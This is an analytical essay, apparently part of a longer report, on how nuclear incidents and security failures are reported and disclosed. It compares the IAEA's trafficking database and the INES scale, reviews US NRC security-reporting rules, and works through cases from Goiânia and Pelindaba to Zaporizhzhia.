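The best reason for secrecy is that police catch most nuclear traffickers by deceiving them. Zaitseva found that police or intelligence work had uncovered nearly all the known attempts to sell material for profit, often with agents posing as buyers. In December 2001 Russian police arrested members of a gang from Balashikha, near Moscow, who were trying to sell a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. The operation had apparently lasted several years. A public notice about the missing uranium during that time could have warned the gang that the police were looking for it.

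But investigations eventually end, usually with a trial that reporters can attend. An ongoing investigation is therefore a reason to delay publication, yet the ITDB's summaries of individual cases stay closed indefinitely.

Governments might also refuse to take part in an open system. Many treat such incidents as classified at home, and the IAEA regards confidentiality as essential to their trust, according to Casey. Participation grew from 140 states in early 2020 to 145 by 2023, but nobody has run an open version of the ITDB for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to confidentiality. Confidentiality has not been enough to get full reports. Potter and Sokova found that Georgia had never told the IAEA about highly enriched uranium that went missing from an institute in Sukhumi during the 1990s, although it could have done so in confidence.

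Another worry is that reports could prompt copycats and hoaxes. Smirnov did steal uranium after reading about it in a newspaper, but the article that tempted him was about its price. A notice that a source had gone missing, with no mention of its value or how the thief got in, would have helped him much less.

Hoaxers may benefit from official silence. In 2001 newspapers reported seizures of "weapons-grade" uranium in Batumi, Georgia, and in Istanbul. Potter and Sokova cite both reports as false alarms about material that was useless for a bomb, and note that the press rarely covers corrections. Swindlers selling worthless metal benefit when buyers believe such stories. One purpose of the ITDB from the beginning was to give journalists reliable basic information, which is difficult to do with annual totals.

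### The case against

A government that reports to the ITDB describes its own failures, and no outsider can check its account. Russia told the IAEA that it had seized about 3 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium in St Petersburg in 1994, and the case went into the database as a confirmed incident. Potter and Sokova could find no independent evidence of the seizure and no report that anyone had stood trial. Some Russian analysts suspected that officials had invented or altered the case to have something to give the IAEA.

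Secrecy can also protect reputations. The IAEA classes reports on the ITDB website as restricted information unless the reporting state decides otherwise. Its definition of restricted information includes material whose release could cause the agency "inconvenience and embarrassment". Those are poor reasons for withholding a report about a lost radioactive source, and people outside the system can't tell whether a report was withheld for those reasons or for good ones.

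Uneven reporting is harder to correct when the public doesn't know which countries aren't reporting. Participating states can see this and could press each other in private, but legislators and journalists don't have the information they would need to ask a government why it has reported nothing for ten years.

The people who handle the sources also miss lessons they could use. A haulage firm can learn from the factsheet that transport is a weak point, but not whether thieves usually break into parked trucks or take the whole vehicle, or which precautions have failed. The IAEA suggests that points of contact tell licence holders about relevant thefts case by case, so whether a firm hears anything depends on one official in its own country.

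### Counts by outsiders

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with their own databases. A group at Stanford University started one in 1999 that combined government-confirmed cases with press and other open reports, and the University of Salzburg took it over in 2004. Zaitseva counted more than 2,440 incidents in it from 1991 to 2009. The IAEA's published total at the time was 1,562, but that covered only 1993 to 2008. The IAEA total had reached 1,823 by the end of 2009, according to the yearly counts in Gredinger's chart. The remaining difference of about 620 includes incidents from before 1993 and reports that no government had confirmed.

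The difference was much greater for the most dangerous material. Zaitseva listed 19 incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium that states had confirmed to the IAEA, totaling about 8.25 kilograms. She added seven, including Podolsk, that she considered highly credible but that the governments concerned had not confirmed. Those seven involved 30.8 kilograms, so the official list had nearly three-quarters of the cases but only about a fifth of the material. All seven took place in Russia or Georgia, the region that had prompted the IAEA to set up the database.

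One disputed case accounts for much of the gap. In 1998 Russia's security service announced that it had stopped workers at a nuclear site in the Chelyabinsk region from stealing 18.5 kilograms. According to Potter and Sokova, some Russian researchers think the service's local branch made up the story to impress its headquarters. If that case is excluded, the official list covers about 40% of the material. The doubtful St Petersburg seizure makes up more than a third of the official 8.25 kilograms, so the confirmed figure may be too high as well as incomplete.

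Outsiders could make this comparison only because the IAEA had released some details of individual cases. In November 2001 it gave journalists a list of confirmed incidents involving plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Potter and Sokova checked the list entry by entry and found which cases were missing. With only a total in kilograms, they could have seen that the two records disagreed, but not which cases accounted for the difference.

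The Salzburg researchers also recorded 35 malevolent acts by 2010, such as deliberately irradiating people or contaminating their homes. The ITDB had recorded no more than seven malicious uses by 2024. The definitions are similar enough that wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the 35 may be false reports, and governments may have kept some real attacks out of the ITDB.

Open sources contain errors that official confirmation helps to correct. Of 50 reported cases of weapons-usable material in the Salzburg database, Zaitseva considered only 26 credible. Estimates of the missing Sukhumi uranium range from 655 grams to 2 kilograms or more, partly because one official at the institute gave different accounts in different interviews.

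The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California built a second database, which anyone could download. It drew on regulators' published reports and press coverage in eleven languages. Meyer, Lengacher and Oh's *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* reports 167 incidents in 2019, 22 fewer than the IAEA. Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* reports 352 for 2020 and 2021 together, compared with the IAEA's 231. Gredinger's later chart puts the IAEA's figure for those two years at 245.

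From 2013 to 2021, the two counts are close. The centre has 1,558 incidents, and Gredinger's yearly figures add up to 1,595. But the two lists probably contain many different incidents, so the similar totals don't show that the public record was nearly complete or that confidentiality hid very little. In 2019, 83% of the centre's entries came from six countries that require public reports: Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The IAEA had reports from 36 states that year. Without the ITDB's entries, nobody can work out how far the lists overlap.

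Both counts are probably far too low. Meyer found Russian government documents that recorded 192 radiation accidents and losses of control over sources in Russia in 2019. The ITDB received 189 reports worldwide that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Russian one includes events that would not qualify for the ITDB, such as travellers setting off radiation alarms at the border. Still, unless most of the Russian cases fall outside the ITDB's scope, many incidents are never reported to it.

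The centre's work is the clearest evidence that lessons from incidents can be made public. In the six countries, published reports often explain what the licence holder changed afterwards. In 2019, for example, a hospital in Daytona, Florida, lost a tiny radioactive implant after removing it from a patient, and then tightened its controls. In the same year, a technician in Duluth, Minnesota, drove off with an unsecured density gauge in a truck with its tailgate open. Other firms can learn from these accounts, which seem of little use to a smuggler. The centre attributed 64% of the incidents in 2020 and 2021 to human failure, meaning carelessness or ignored procedures, and most of those cases involve no undercover operation that publication could expose.

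The evidence therefore supports keeping only a fairly small part of the ITDB confidential, mainly open criminal cases and details that would help a thief. Potter and Sokova accepted in 2002 that some information had to remain classified, but saw considerable room for openness about the rest. The IAEA's form would make this easy, since the basic facts are already in Part 1, separate from the narrative. A state could publish Part 1 once it had recovered the material or closed the case. The main risk is that some governments would then report less, and the outside databases can't show how many would.

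The centre's database hasn't been updated since February 2023, so it can't be used to check the 236 reports of 2025 either.

### INES and the ITDB compared

On the three design questions, INES and the ITDB differ most in who may read the reports.

| Design question | INES | ITDB |
|---|---|---|
| What must people report? | There is no international duty. The IAEA encourages countries to share civilian safety events at Level 2 or above, and others of international interest. These can include near misses. | There is no duty under the ITDB. The IAEA encourages states to report any material outside regulatory control, including losses, foiled thefts and scams. |
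| Who may read the reports? | Anyone can read a rating on the public website for 12 months. Only registered experts can open the technical documents. | Up to five officials per state have direct access and can inform colleagues who need to know. International organisations see Part 1. The public sees totals. |
| How soon must the reports arrive? | Within 24 hours if possible. Countries can give a provisional rating and settle the final one later, ideally within six months. | Within 24 hours if possible, which states rarely manage. They can send minor incidents in quarterly batches and update any entry later. |

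## Disclosure rules for safety and security after September 2001

As a general rule, nuclear safety specialists share their reports openly and withhold only information that could help an attacker, while nuclear security specialists share theirs only with people who need the information.

The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by a group of senior safety experts, explains why operators can share safety problems more openly than security problems. Accidents at different plants often have the same causes, so an operator that describes its mistake helps others avoid it. Describing a faulty pump publicly doesn't make it more likely to fail, but describing a gap in a fence could help someone get through it. The experts also worry that news of one attack might encourage another.

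Security staff often come from the police or the armed forces, where secrecy is normal, while plant staff are mostly engineers and technicians. Security also depends on intelligence about threats, which governments hold and operators usually can't see. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments paid much more attention to sabotage of nuclear plants, and the secrecy already customary in security work began to affect information that had been public.

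### What the treaties require

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers civil nuclear power plants on land and works mainly through peer pressure. Member countries hold review meetings at most three years apart. Before each meeting, every country writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The other countries read the report, ask questions and discuss it with that country's officials. The countries then agree on a summary for the public.

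Even this treaty limits openness. Discussions of the national reports are confidential, and a country can withhold commercial secrets or information about national security and the protection of its plants. But a government that wants to keep a safety problem secret must still face questions from foreign regulators who know what to look for. The IAEA's *Communication and Consultation with Interested Parties by the Regulatory Body* goes further and recommends "a culture of transparency and openness" on safety matters towards everyone with a legitimate concern.

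The main security treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, dates from 1979 and has no comparable review of national reports. If someone steals nuclear material, the country must take steps as soon as possible to inform other countries that seem to be concerned. Article 6 limits what it has to tell them. Countries must protect information they receive in confidence, and a country may withhold information if its own law forbids disclosure or if disclosure would endanger its security or the protection of the material. The country that lost the material decides whether that exception applies.

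A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended the treaty to cover sabotage, nuclear facilities, and nuclear material used or stored within one country. A country must now take steps to inform others if it thinks sabotage on its territory is likely to expose them to radiation. But the amendment also made confidentiality one of the treaty's twelve fundamental principles. Under this principle, countries should protect information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise the security of nuclear material or facilities.

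The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information*, guide 23-G in its security series, advises governments on applying that principle. A later IAEA draft guide (2024) defines sensitive information as information, including software, whose disclosure, alteration or loss "could compromise nuclear security". The definition depends on the possible harm, so a document engineers wrote purely for safety can also be sensitive.

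### Where openness and secrecy collide

Engineers routinely estimate which combinations of equipment failures could lead to a large release of radioactive material. Plants use the results to decide which equipment to improve first, but a saboteur could use them to choose targets. The IAEA's experts therefore advise protecting the details of such studies, although they count as safety work. They give the same advice about safety events that reveal a security weakness.

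The experts also say that it may be right to publish some security information in general terms, because people who live near a plant have a reasonable interest in knowing whether it is well guarded. They leave these decisions to managers and offer no test for making them. European regulators have also found the boundary between disclosure and secrecy awkward. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, lists communication, transparency and confidentiality first among the areas where safety and security meet.

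### Two kinds of report to one regulator

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, oversees both safety and security at civil plants. If a running reactor shuts down automatically because of a fault, the operator must phone the NRC within four hours, and the NRC posts a notice on its website. For many safety events, the operator must also send a "licensee event report" within 60 days, explaining the cause and the operator's response. Anyone can read these reports in the NRC's online library.

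An operator that catches an intruder must phone the same NRC operations centre as it would for a safety event, also within four hours, and must also send a written report within 60 days. Power plants use the same form for both kinds of event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023) sets the deadline for the call by how serious the event is.

| Deadline | Security event at a plant |
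|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An attack is happening or imminent, or officials warn of one within 12 hours |
| 1 hour | Someone steals or tries to steal nuclear material, does serious damage, or tampers with a reactor and interrupts its operation |
| 4 hours | An intruder gets in or tries to, or staff discover a weakness that could defeat the plant's defences |
| 8 hours | A security failure could let someone in, and the plant has not covered it in time |
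| No call, but an internal record within 24 hours | A similar failure that the plant covered in time |

The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) set these deadlines. Before then, operators had one hour to report any security event that required a report. Older accounts cite section 73.71 of the NRC's regulations, but as of August 2026, section 73.1200 covers the phone calls and section 73.1205 covers the written reports. The safety equivalents are sections 50.72 and 50.73.

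A written security report contains much of what another plant would need to learn from the event. It must give the root cause, any human error and whether earlier remedies had failed, and it must be clear to a security specialist who has never seen the site. Access is more restricted than for a safety report because a security report will often contain Safeguards Information, a legal category for details, such as a plant's defences, that the government protects but has not classified. Readers need a background check and a "need to know", according to the NRC. In the years after 2001, the NRC proposed to widen the category considerably.

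Operators can call the NRC before determining whether anyone meant harm. They can report an event under both the safety and security rules in a single call, naming each rule that applies. If the police later conclude there was no malicious motive, the operator can retract the security report.

A separate set of rules for cyberattacks has been much less useful. The NRC introduced it in 2015, as section 73.77, but by June 2026 no operator had reported anything under it. Operators had used the safety or security rules instead. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026) proposes to make that the official practice, with the choice of rules depending on whether the event affected a safety or a security function.

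### What the NRC withdrew in 2004

The NRC used to be more open about security. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a US advocacy group, people involved in designing the NRC's present inspection system in about 1999 debated whether publishing security findings would reveal too much to saboteurs, but the NRC published them anyway. CBS News' *Feds Mum On Nuclear Lapses* reported that for nearly three years after the September 2001 attacks, the NRC still gave the public regular updates on security weaknesses at the country's 103 reactors, such as broken fences and poor training.

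In August 2004 the NRC announced that it would stop disclosing these weaknesses and any action it took against the operators, saying it had to keep the information from terrorists. Critics replied that the secrecy would erode public confidence in the agency. In September the NRC (2004) confirmed that some security information from its inspections would no longer be public, and in October it temporarily closed its whole online library to check for other sensitive documents. The closure also cut off public access to safety documents that had nothing to do with physical security.

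The NRC later restored some public access to security information. Its commissioners had ordered a public annual summary of security performance when they withdrew the findings, and Congress required an annual report in 2005. In 2006 the commissioners decided to publish the cover letters of future security inspection reports, according to EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*. Someone living near a plant could then see that an inspection had taken place, but could not read the detailed findings.

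The annual report covers the NRC's best-known security test, the "force-on-force" exercise, in which a trained team stages a mock attack on a plant. In 2006 the NRC carried out 298 security inspections at power plants, 21 of them force-on-force, according to its public letter to Congress. Another version of the letter includes the factories that handle bomb-grade material and gives totals of 312 and 23, so those factories had 14 inspections, including two mock attacks. The reports also give the number of exercises in which the attackers would have destroyed a full set of equipment needed to prevent a radioactive release, but they don't name the plants.

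These figures let Congress and the public see whether the NRC is testing plants and whether any fail, but not which ones failed or why. For the factories that handle bomb-grade material, the public report for 2007 left out even the results; Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Regulators Make Annual Security Report Available to Public* (2008) says they were in the Safeguards Information version. The public report was also hard to find. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC had linked to it from a general list of staff publications but not from its web pages about security or reactors.

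*Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reports that plant owners, instead of the NRC, will lead the security exercises from 2028. The NRC will still review and approve the scenarios under the revised process (NRC, 2026). But the public sees only totals, so it won't be able to tell whether a run of good results means better defences or easier tests.

### Three claims behind the secrecy

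The case for withholding reports of security weaknesses depends on the claims that attackers read them, that the weaknesses take a long time to fix, and that other plants have the same weaknesses.

The claim about attackers is plausible. The NRC assumes in its rules that people planning an attack first gather information and watch the site, so it requires operators to report anyone who questions staff about security or flies a drone nearby. But publication helps outsiders much more than it helps employees. The employees who stole weapons-grade material in the 1990s did not need a report to learn which doors were unwatched. Outsiders can also see some weaknesses from the road. Secrecy is most useful for weaknesses that outsiders could not discover for themselves, such as a blind spot in an alarm system.

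The NRC expects operators to correct a serious security weakness promptly or to cover it, for example by posting a guard where a camera has failed. Most plants should therefore be able to close the immediate gap in hours or days. A permanent repair may take months, and a guard at a broken camera is a poorer defence than a working camera. This is a good reason to delay publication until the repair is complete, but not for longer.

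The NRC (2006) made much the same point when it learned that some older security documents were still in public hands. It said they would be of minimal use to an attacker because they were old and plants had improved their defences since September 2001. The agency had an interest in playing down the leak, but if its statement was right, it could have released other old findings without much danger.

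The claim about other plants is the hardest to answer. Suppose several plants buy the same faulty alarm, and one of them replaces it. A public report would then reveal the weakness to attackers while the other plants still had it. But those plants won't know to replace their alarms unless someone tells them. A shared weakness is therefore a reason to withhold the report from the public for longer and to send it quickly to every other operator.

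None of these claims applies well to failures such as skipped patrols or poor training, which are also the most embarrassing to an operator. A manager can correct these failures quickly, and an attacker gains little from learning about them afterwards.

### The argument for shared lessons

Matthew Bunn of Harvard University and Scott Sagan of Stanford University argue that security organisations should study their failures as carefully as safety organisations do. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), they collect cases in which trusted employees turned against their employers. Many come from outside the nuclear industry, including the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by her own bodyguards in 1984. One of their main lessons is that managers tend to believe insider betrayal can't happen in their own organisation. Secrecy makes this mistake easier, because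 a manager who never hears about failures at similar sites has little reason to expect one.

The NRC had trouble spreading lessons between plants before it withdrew its findings from public view. In 2003 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the agency had no routine way to collect the results of its security inspections, look for common problems and pass the lessons to other plants. According to EHS Today, the GAO thought such a system could help plants improve. To spread the lessons, someone had to compare the findings and tell plants what to do about them, as well as publish each one.

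The same audit found that plants had used more guards in the mock attacks than on a normal day, and that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried rubber guns. These published criticisms showed Congress that the tests were too easy without exposing a weakness at any particular plant. In 2004, members of the public wrote to the NRC to object when the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at many plants, so it would be testing its own work. People could object to this conflict of interest only because they knew who had the contract.

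Two break-ins provide better evidence of what publicity can change.

In the early hours of 8 November 2007, four armed men got through an electrified fence at Pelindaba, a nuclear research centre near Pretoria. South Africa kept weapons-grade uranium from its former bomb programme there. The men reached the emergency control centre, shot an officer and spent about 45 minutes inside the site. A second group tried to get in elsewhere and fled when a guard fired at them. Neither group reached the uranium.

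South African newspapers reported the attack within days. The state company that runs Pelindaba suspended some of its security staff and promised improvements. In January 2008, IAEA experts visited at the government's invitation. They found no evidence that the attackers had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas, and they supported the plans to improve security. Because the attack was public, researchers such as Bunn had a real example of an attack by two armed groups, which other countries could use to test whether their defences were realistic.

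But South Africa did not publish its investigation. Outsiders suspected that someone inside had helped the attackers, who seemed to know how to disable the fence, but no public account established whether this was true. Managers elsewhere learned that such an attack was possible but not which precautions would have stopped it. It is also unclear how much of the response was due to publicity. A government might well improve security after armed men shoot an officer at a uranium store, even if the press never reports it.

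The authorities explained much more about a break-in at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. On 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores much of its bomb-grade uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hit it with hammers. The Department of Energy owns the site, so the NRC's rules did not apply.

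About a month later, the department's inspector general published an unclassified report on what had gone wrong. The activists had set off alarms, but the guards were used to false alarms and responded slowly. An important camera had not worked for months. The site had relied too heavily on guards to make up for broken equipment, and the inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude". By then the department had temporarily stopped nuclear operations at Y-12 and started repairing the equipment. The guard company lost its contract, and Congress held hearings.

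Federal officials at Y-12 had known about the backlog of repairs that left cameras broken, but believed they should not interfere in how the contractor ran the site. The people with access to the restricted information knew enough to fix the problem, but didn't do so until the break-in became a public scandal. This matters to the argument over secrecy because restricted reports work only if their readers have the authority and a strong enough reason to act.

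The break-ins at Y-12 and Pelindaba show that a government can explain a serious security failure in public, soon after it happens, without describing everything an attacker would want to know. The inspector general's report on Y-12 contained general lessons about false alarms and repairs that any guarded site could use. But the two cases can't show that publicity usually improves security. Both are famous because the break-ins were impossible to hide, and the activists at Y-12 wanted attention. If restricted reports have led other sites to repair their cameras before anyone broke in, the public would probably never have heard of it.

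### Designs between openness and secrecy

Regulators can share a report with every operator without making it public. In July 2006 the NRC sent plants a notice about searching people and packages, and in November it sent another about keeping track of nuclear material. The title of the second, NRC's *Information Notice 2006-25* (2006), is public and includes the words "lessons learned", but the contents are closed. Notices like these give operators some of the shared lessons that the GAO had found missing. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, which opened in Vienna in 2008, lets security managers from different countries compare their practices in a similar way. The main drawback is that few people outside the industry will notice if operators ignore the lessons.

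If weaknesses take time to fix, delayed publication would be a better response. According to a staff paper, the commissioners asked the NRC's staff after 2004 whether it would be feasible to publish inspection reports once operators had completed their long-term repairs. If other plants had the same weakness, the NRC would also have to wait for them to fix it. The cover letters that the NRC chose to publish in 2006 can be released sooner but contain far less information.

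Totals, like those in the NRC's annual report, are the safest information to publish but the least useful for learning. They can show that a regulator is doing its inspections, and perhaps that a problem is getting worse. The ITDB's public factsheets have the same limitation.

The NRC also lets operators log minor security problems in the same system as other plant faults, while limiting access to the sensitive details. Staff can then see, for example, that a type of lock keeps failing without learning which door is affected. The NRC introduced this option so that plants could track trends without exposing their weaknesses. Reports to the public could be divided in the same way, with the cause and remedy in an open section and the location in a closed one.

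All of these designs depend on somebody writing a full account. The NRC's 2026 proposal would end the 60-day written report for security events that licensees must first report within 15 minutes or 8 hours. The agency argues that its staff would investigate an attack on site anyway, and that inspectors could follow up minor failures at their next routine visit. It estimates that the full set of changes, most of which are unrelated to reporting, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the aim is simply to save reactor owners money.

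The NRC may be right that an inspector would give a better account of an attack than the operator. Its argument is weaker for the minor failures, because its staff also want to inspect less. *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they have proposed cutting direct security inspection hours by about half. Inspectors would then have less time to find out why a lock or camera failed, and operators would no longer have to explain the failure in writing. In February 2026 the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 23 November, but in July it extended the public comment period.

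## Thefts, sabotage and wartime attacks that fit neither system neatly

The IAEA leaflet *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* rules out rating "security-related events or malicious acts to deliberately expose people to radiation". Countries can still rate thefts of radioactive sources, because INES measures only the radiation danger, so one theft can lead to both a public rating and a confidential ITDB entry. Outsiders can't see the entries, so they can't check how often this happens.

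The IAEA manual gives the loss and the theft of a radioactive source the same level, so officials can rate the event without knowing how the source disappeared. The level depends on how dangerous the source is. For each radioactive substance, the IAEA has set an amount, called the D value, that could severely injure people if mishandled. Officials divide the activity of the missing source by the D value. A result of 1,000 or more means Level 3 while the source is missing, a result from 1 up to 1,000 means Level 2, and a result from 0.01 up to 1 means Level 1.

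In one of the manual's examples, somebody steals a device containing 4 terabecquerels of iridium-192, the substance that disappeared in Basra. Its D value is 0.08 terabecquerels:

4 ÷ 0.08 = 50

The theft is therefore provisionally rated Level 2. A day later, searchers find the device undamaged in a ditch, and officials lower the rating to Level 1. In another example, somebody deliberately opens a package of cobalt-60 during transport. This is also rated Level 1 because the source has lost its shielding, and the person's motive does not affect the rating.

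The rules are less clear about sabotage. An official could rate the effect of a sabotaged pump and ignore the saboteur, as with a theft, or could decide that the whole event is "security-related" and leave it unrated. The exclusion of security-related events includes no test for choosing between these readings. The IAEA's current web page on the scale mentions theft but does not repeat the exclusion.

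### Goiânia, 1987

In September 1987, two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium-137 source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and sold it for scrap. The capsule ruptured, and people passed around the powder inside because it glowed blue. It took about two weeks for a physicist to identify the radiation, and four people died.

Nobody had reported the source missing, so the authorities learned of the theft only after people fell ill. Neither INES nor the ITDB existed yet. The INES leaflet now lists Goiânia at Level 5, the level for several deaths from radiation, and describes the source as "abandoned and ruptured" without mentioning that anyone took it. That description is reasonable for a safety scale, because the scavengers were after metal and the clinic's former owners contributed as much to the accident by leaving the source behind.

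The IAEA eventually published a full public account of the accident, the first in a series that had reached 21 reports by 2022.

### Mexico, 2013

At about 2 a.m. on 2 December 2013, armed men attacked a driver and his assistant at a petrol station near Mexico City and stole their truck. It was carrying part of a radiotherapy machine, with a cobalt-60 source inside, from a hospital in Tijuana to a waste store. The transport company told the nuclear regulator at 8.13 a.m., according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Incident in Hueypoxtla* (2022).

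The regulator told the police and a national committee on terrorism and disarmament about the theft before it knew whether the men had wanted the truck or the cobalt. By 1 p.m. eight regional governments had a bulletin about the danger. On 3 December the regulator notified the IAEA through the secure emergency website, and the authorities issued a statement to the press. The IAEA (2013) then published a notice of the theft.

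The thieves had already sold the truck to a scrap dealer. His workers took the machine apart, and a 16-year-old among them became dizzy and vomited. Early on 3 December they dumped the unshielded source by a field in Hueypoxtla, where a farmworker picked it up, carried it on his shoulder and hid it under straw. Police traced the radiation to the field the next day, and a police robot recovered the source on 10 December. The farmworker had radiation injuries to his shoulder and leg. He and one of the scrap workers had received more than 500 millisieverts, Mexico's limit for protecting radiation workers from such injuries.

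The IAEA credits publicity with making the people who had the source get rid of it. That is possible, but they dumped it early on 3 December, and the only bulletin that the IAEA dates to the day before went to government bodies. The boy's illness could have frightened them just as much. If a warning did reach them, it led them to leave a deadly object where a stranger could pick it up. Publicity probably helped more afterwards, when the farmworker told police about the empty machine part and later showed them where he had hidden the source.

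Mexico filed its INES rating, Level 3, on 10 August 2015, more than twenty months after the theft. The regulator had looked up the source in its national register on the first day and put its activity at 95.24 terabecquerels. The D value for cobalt-60 is 0.03 terabecquerels:

95.24 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 3,175

Any value above 1,000 is Level 3 while the source is missing, so officials could have published a provisional rating that morning. The higher activity reported by the company, 111 terabecquerels, gives the same level.

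If Mexico also reported the theft to the ITDB, the public can see it there only as one of about 400 thefts during transport. The IAEA's report on the case gives far more detail. The driver had stopped overnight at a petrol station, which breached the company's licence, and a cover hid the radiation labels. The truck had no security, and the regulator had not authorised the truck or its crew for the job. The regulator concluded that the theft would very probably not have happened if the company had followed the rules on security, parking and labelling. It fined the company and cancelled its licence. Other haulage firms can learn a good deal from the report, but it came out almost nine years after the theft.

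### Doel 4, 2014

On 5 August 2014, the steam turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor lost about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine seized up and the plant shut down automatically. The oil had drained through an undamaged valve. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* reported that Belgium's nuclear regulator suspected "voluntary manual intervention" and saw no effect on the safety of workers or the public.

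The operator, Electrabel, filed a criminal complaint. Within ten days it also confirmed press reports of "an intentional manipulation", according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). It said no outsider had got into the plant but would not discuss whether an employee was responsible. The public also learned that repairs would cost about €30 million and that investigators were considering terrorism. The seven-year investigation did not identify the person responsible, according to Electrabel's *Doel 4*.

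Neither reporting system has an obvious place for the event. It does not fit the ITDB because no radioactive material went missing. INES excludes turbine faults that do not affect the running reactor, but this one shut the reactor down, so the main obstacle to a rating was that someone had caused the fault deliberately.

The published accounts of the sabotage give no INES level. The IAEA's public website keeps events for only 12 months, so it doesn't show whether Belgium ever reported one.

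The sabotage would probably have been rated at or near the bottom of the scale, because the automatic shutdown worked. The best argument for the exclusion is that such a rating would have been misleading. Level 0 means "no safety significance", which would have been accurate about the radiation, but somebody with access had wrecked the turbine and might try again.

### Zaporizhzhia, from March 2022

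On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded, Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the IAEA about martial law and an alert at Chernobyl. It did so as Ukraine's contact under the Convention on Early Notification, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023). It used this channel even though no accident had triggered the duty to notify.

On 4 March 2022 a projectile hit a training building at the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant and started a fire. Russian forces took control of the site. Zaporizhzhia was the first operating civil nuclear power plant to come under armed attack, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*. The IAEA put its emergency centre on its highest alert for the first time since Fukushima.

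The plant needs electricity to cool its fuel even when the reactors are shut down, and the fighting has repeatedly cut its power lines. By mid-August 2026 it had lost all outside power 25 times, including 13 times in the previous four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*. During these outages, emergency diesel generators have had to run the safety systems.

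Published accounts of these events give no INES level either. Even without the exclusion, the scale would suit them poorly, because officials apply it after an event and the danger at Zaporizhzhia has continued for years. The rule that each country rates its own events is also hard to apply there. The IAEA regards the plant as Ukrainian, so a Ukrainian official would have to rate its events, but Russia controls the site and has sent its own regulator, and Ukrainian inspectors can't freely visit. According to *Радіаційний стан в районі розміщення ЗАЕС на тимчасово-окупованій території* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, the Ukrainian operator lost direct access to the site's radiation readings in May 2023. It now gets them through an IAEA system, sometimes one to three days late.

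Without a rating, officials have had to describe the danger in their own terms. In March 2024 the head of the Ukrainian operating company put the threat at 7 or 8 on an "imaginary ten-point hazard scale", according to Energoatom's *The situation at the seized ZNPP could result in severe consequences* (2024). People who remembered that Chernobyl was rated Level 7 could easily have misunderstood him. In October 2025, after the plant had gone nine days without outside power, the head of Ukraine's regulator called the situation an emergency that had "not yet escalated into an accident" (Media Center Ukraine's *If external power supply to the Zaporizhia Nuclear Power Plant is not* (2025)).

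Inquirer's *Zaporizhzhia nuke plant attacked* reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called drone strikes on the plant in April 2024 "a serious incident". "Serious incident" is also the INES name for Level 3, though Grossi was not giving a rating.

### The IAEA's public statements

The IAEA has kept the public informed about Zaporizhzhia mainly through statements on its website, outside both INES and the ITDB. In the first year it posted more than 140 of them, issued four longer reports and briefed the United Nations. At first it relied on what Ukraine told it, but since September 2022 its own experts at the plant have been able to report what they see.

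The statements can describe a danger without explaining its cause. In an early one, the IAEA reported that the plant had lost the third of its four main power lines the day before, leaving one main line and a standby line available. The safety systems were working, and the Ukrainian regulator did not yet know why the line had failed. Readers could learn how much protection the plant had left before anyone established whether a shell or a technical fault had caused the failure.

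The IAEA has also published some information about security. In its first annual report on the war, it disclosed that a Russian contractor had been changing the physical protection of the used-fuel store without approval from Ukraine's regulator. The report doesn't describe the changes, so it is of little use to an attacker. The agency has also made public a report to its governing board, *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), that is marked "For official use only".

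Without a rating scale, readers have to work out for themselves which of the many statements describes the most dangerous event. A scale would at least make a dangerous week stand out. According to 112.ua's *Zaporizhzhia NPP under occupation*, the IAEA also did not provide enough information to assess the plant's safety. A rating could not fix this, because whoever assigned it would need the same missing information.

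### The Chernobyl shelter, February 2025

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 14 February 2025, a drone hit the New Safe Confinement, the arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor 4. IAEA staff at the site heard the explosion. The agency posted on social media that radiation was normal and that it had no sign of a breach on the inside, according to World Nuclear News' *Chernobyl's protective shelter damaged 'by drone strike'*.

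The plant issued its own statement the same day (Chornobyl NPP's *Russian drone attacked New Safe Confinement* (2025)). Ukraine's regulator reported that radiation had not changed as of 8 a.m., but said it needed to investigate further before judging the effect on the shelter's safety (Censor.NET's *Russian drone damaged shell of Chornobyl NPP shelter*). France's nuclear safety authority published a bulletin that day noting that media images showed no major damage inside the arch (ASNR's *Chernobyl nuclear power plant new safe confinement arch* (2025)).

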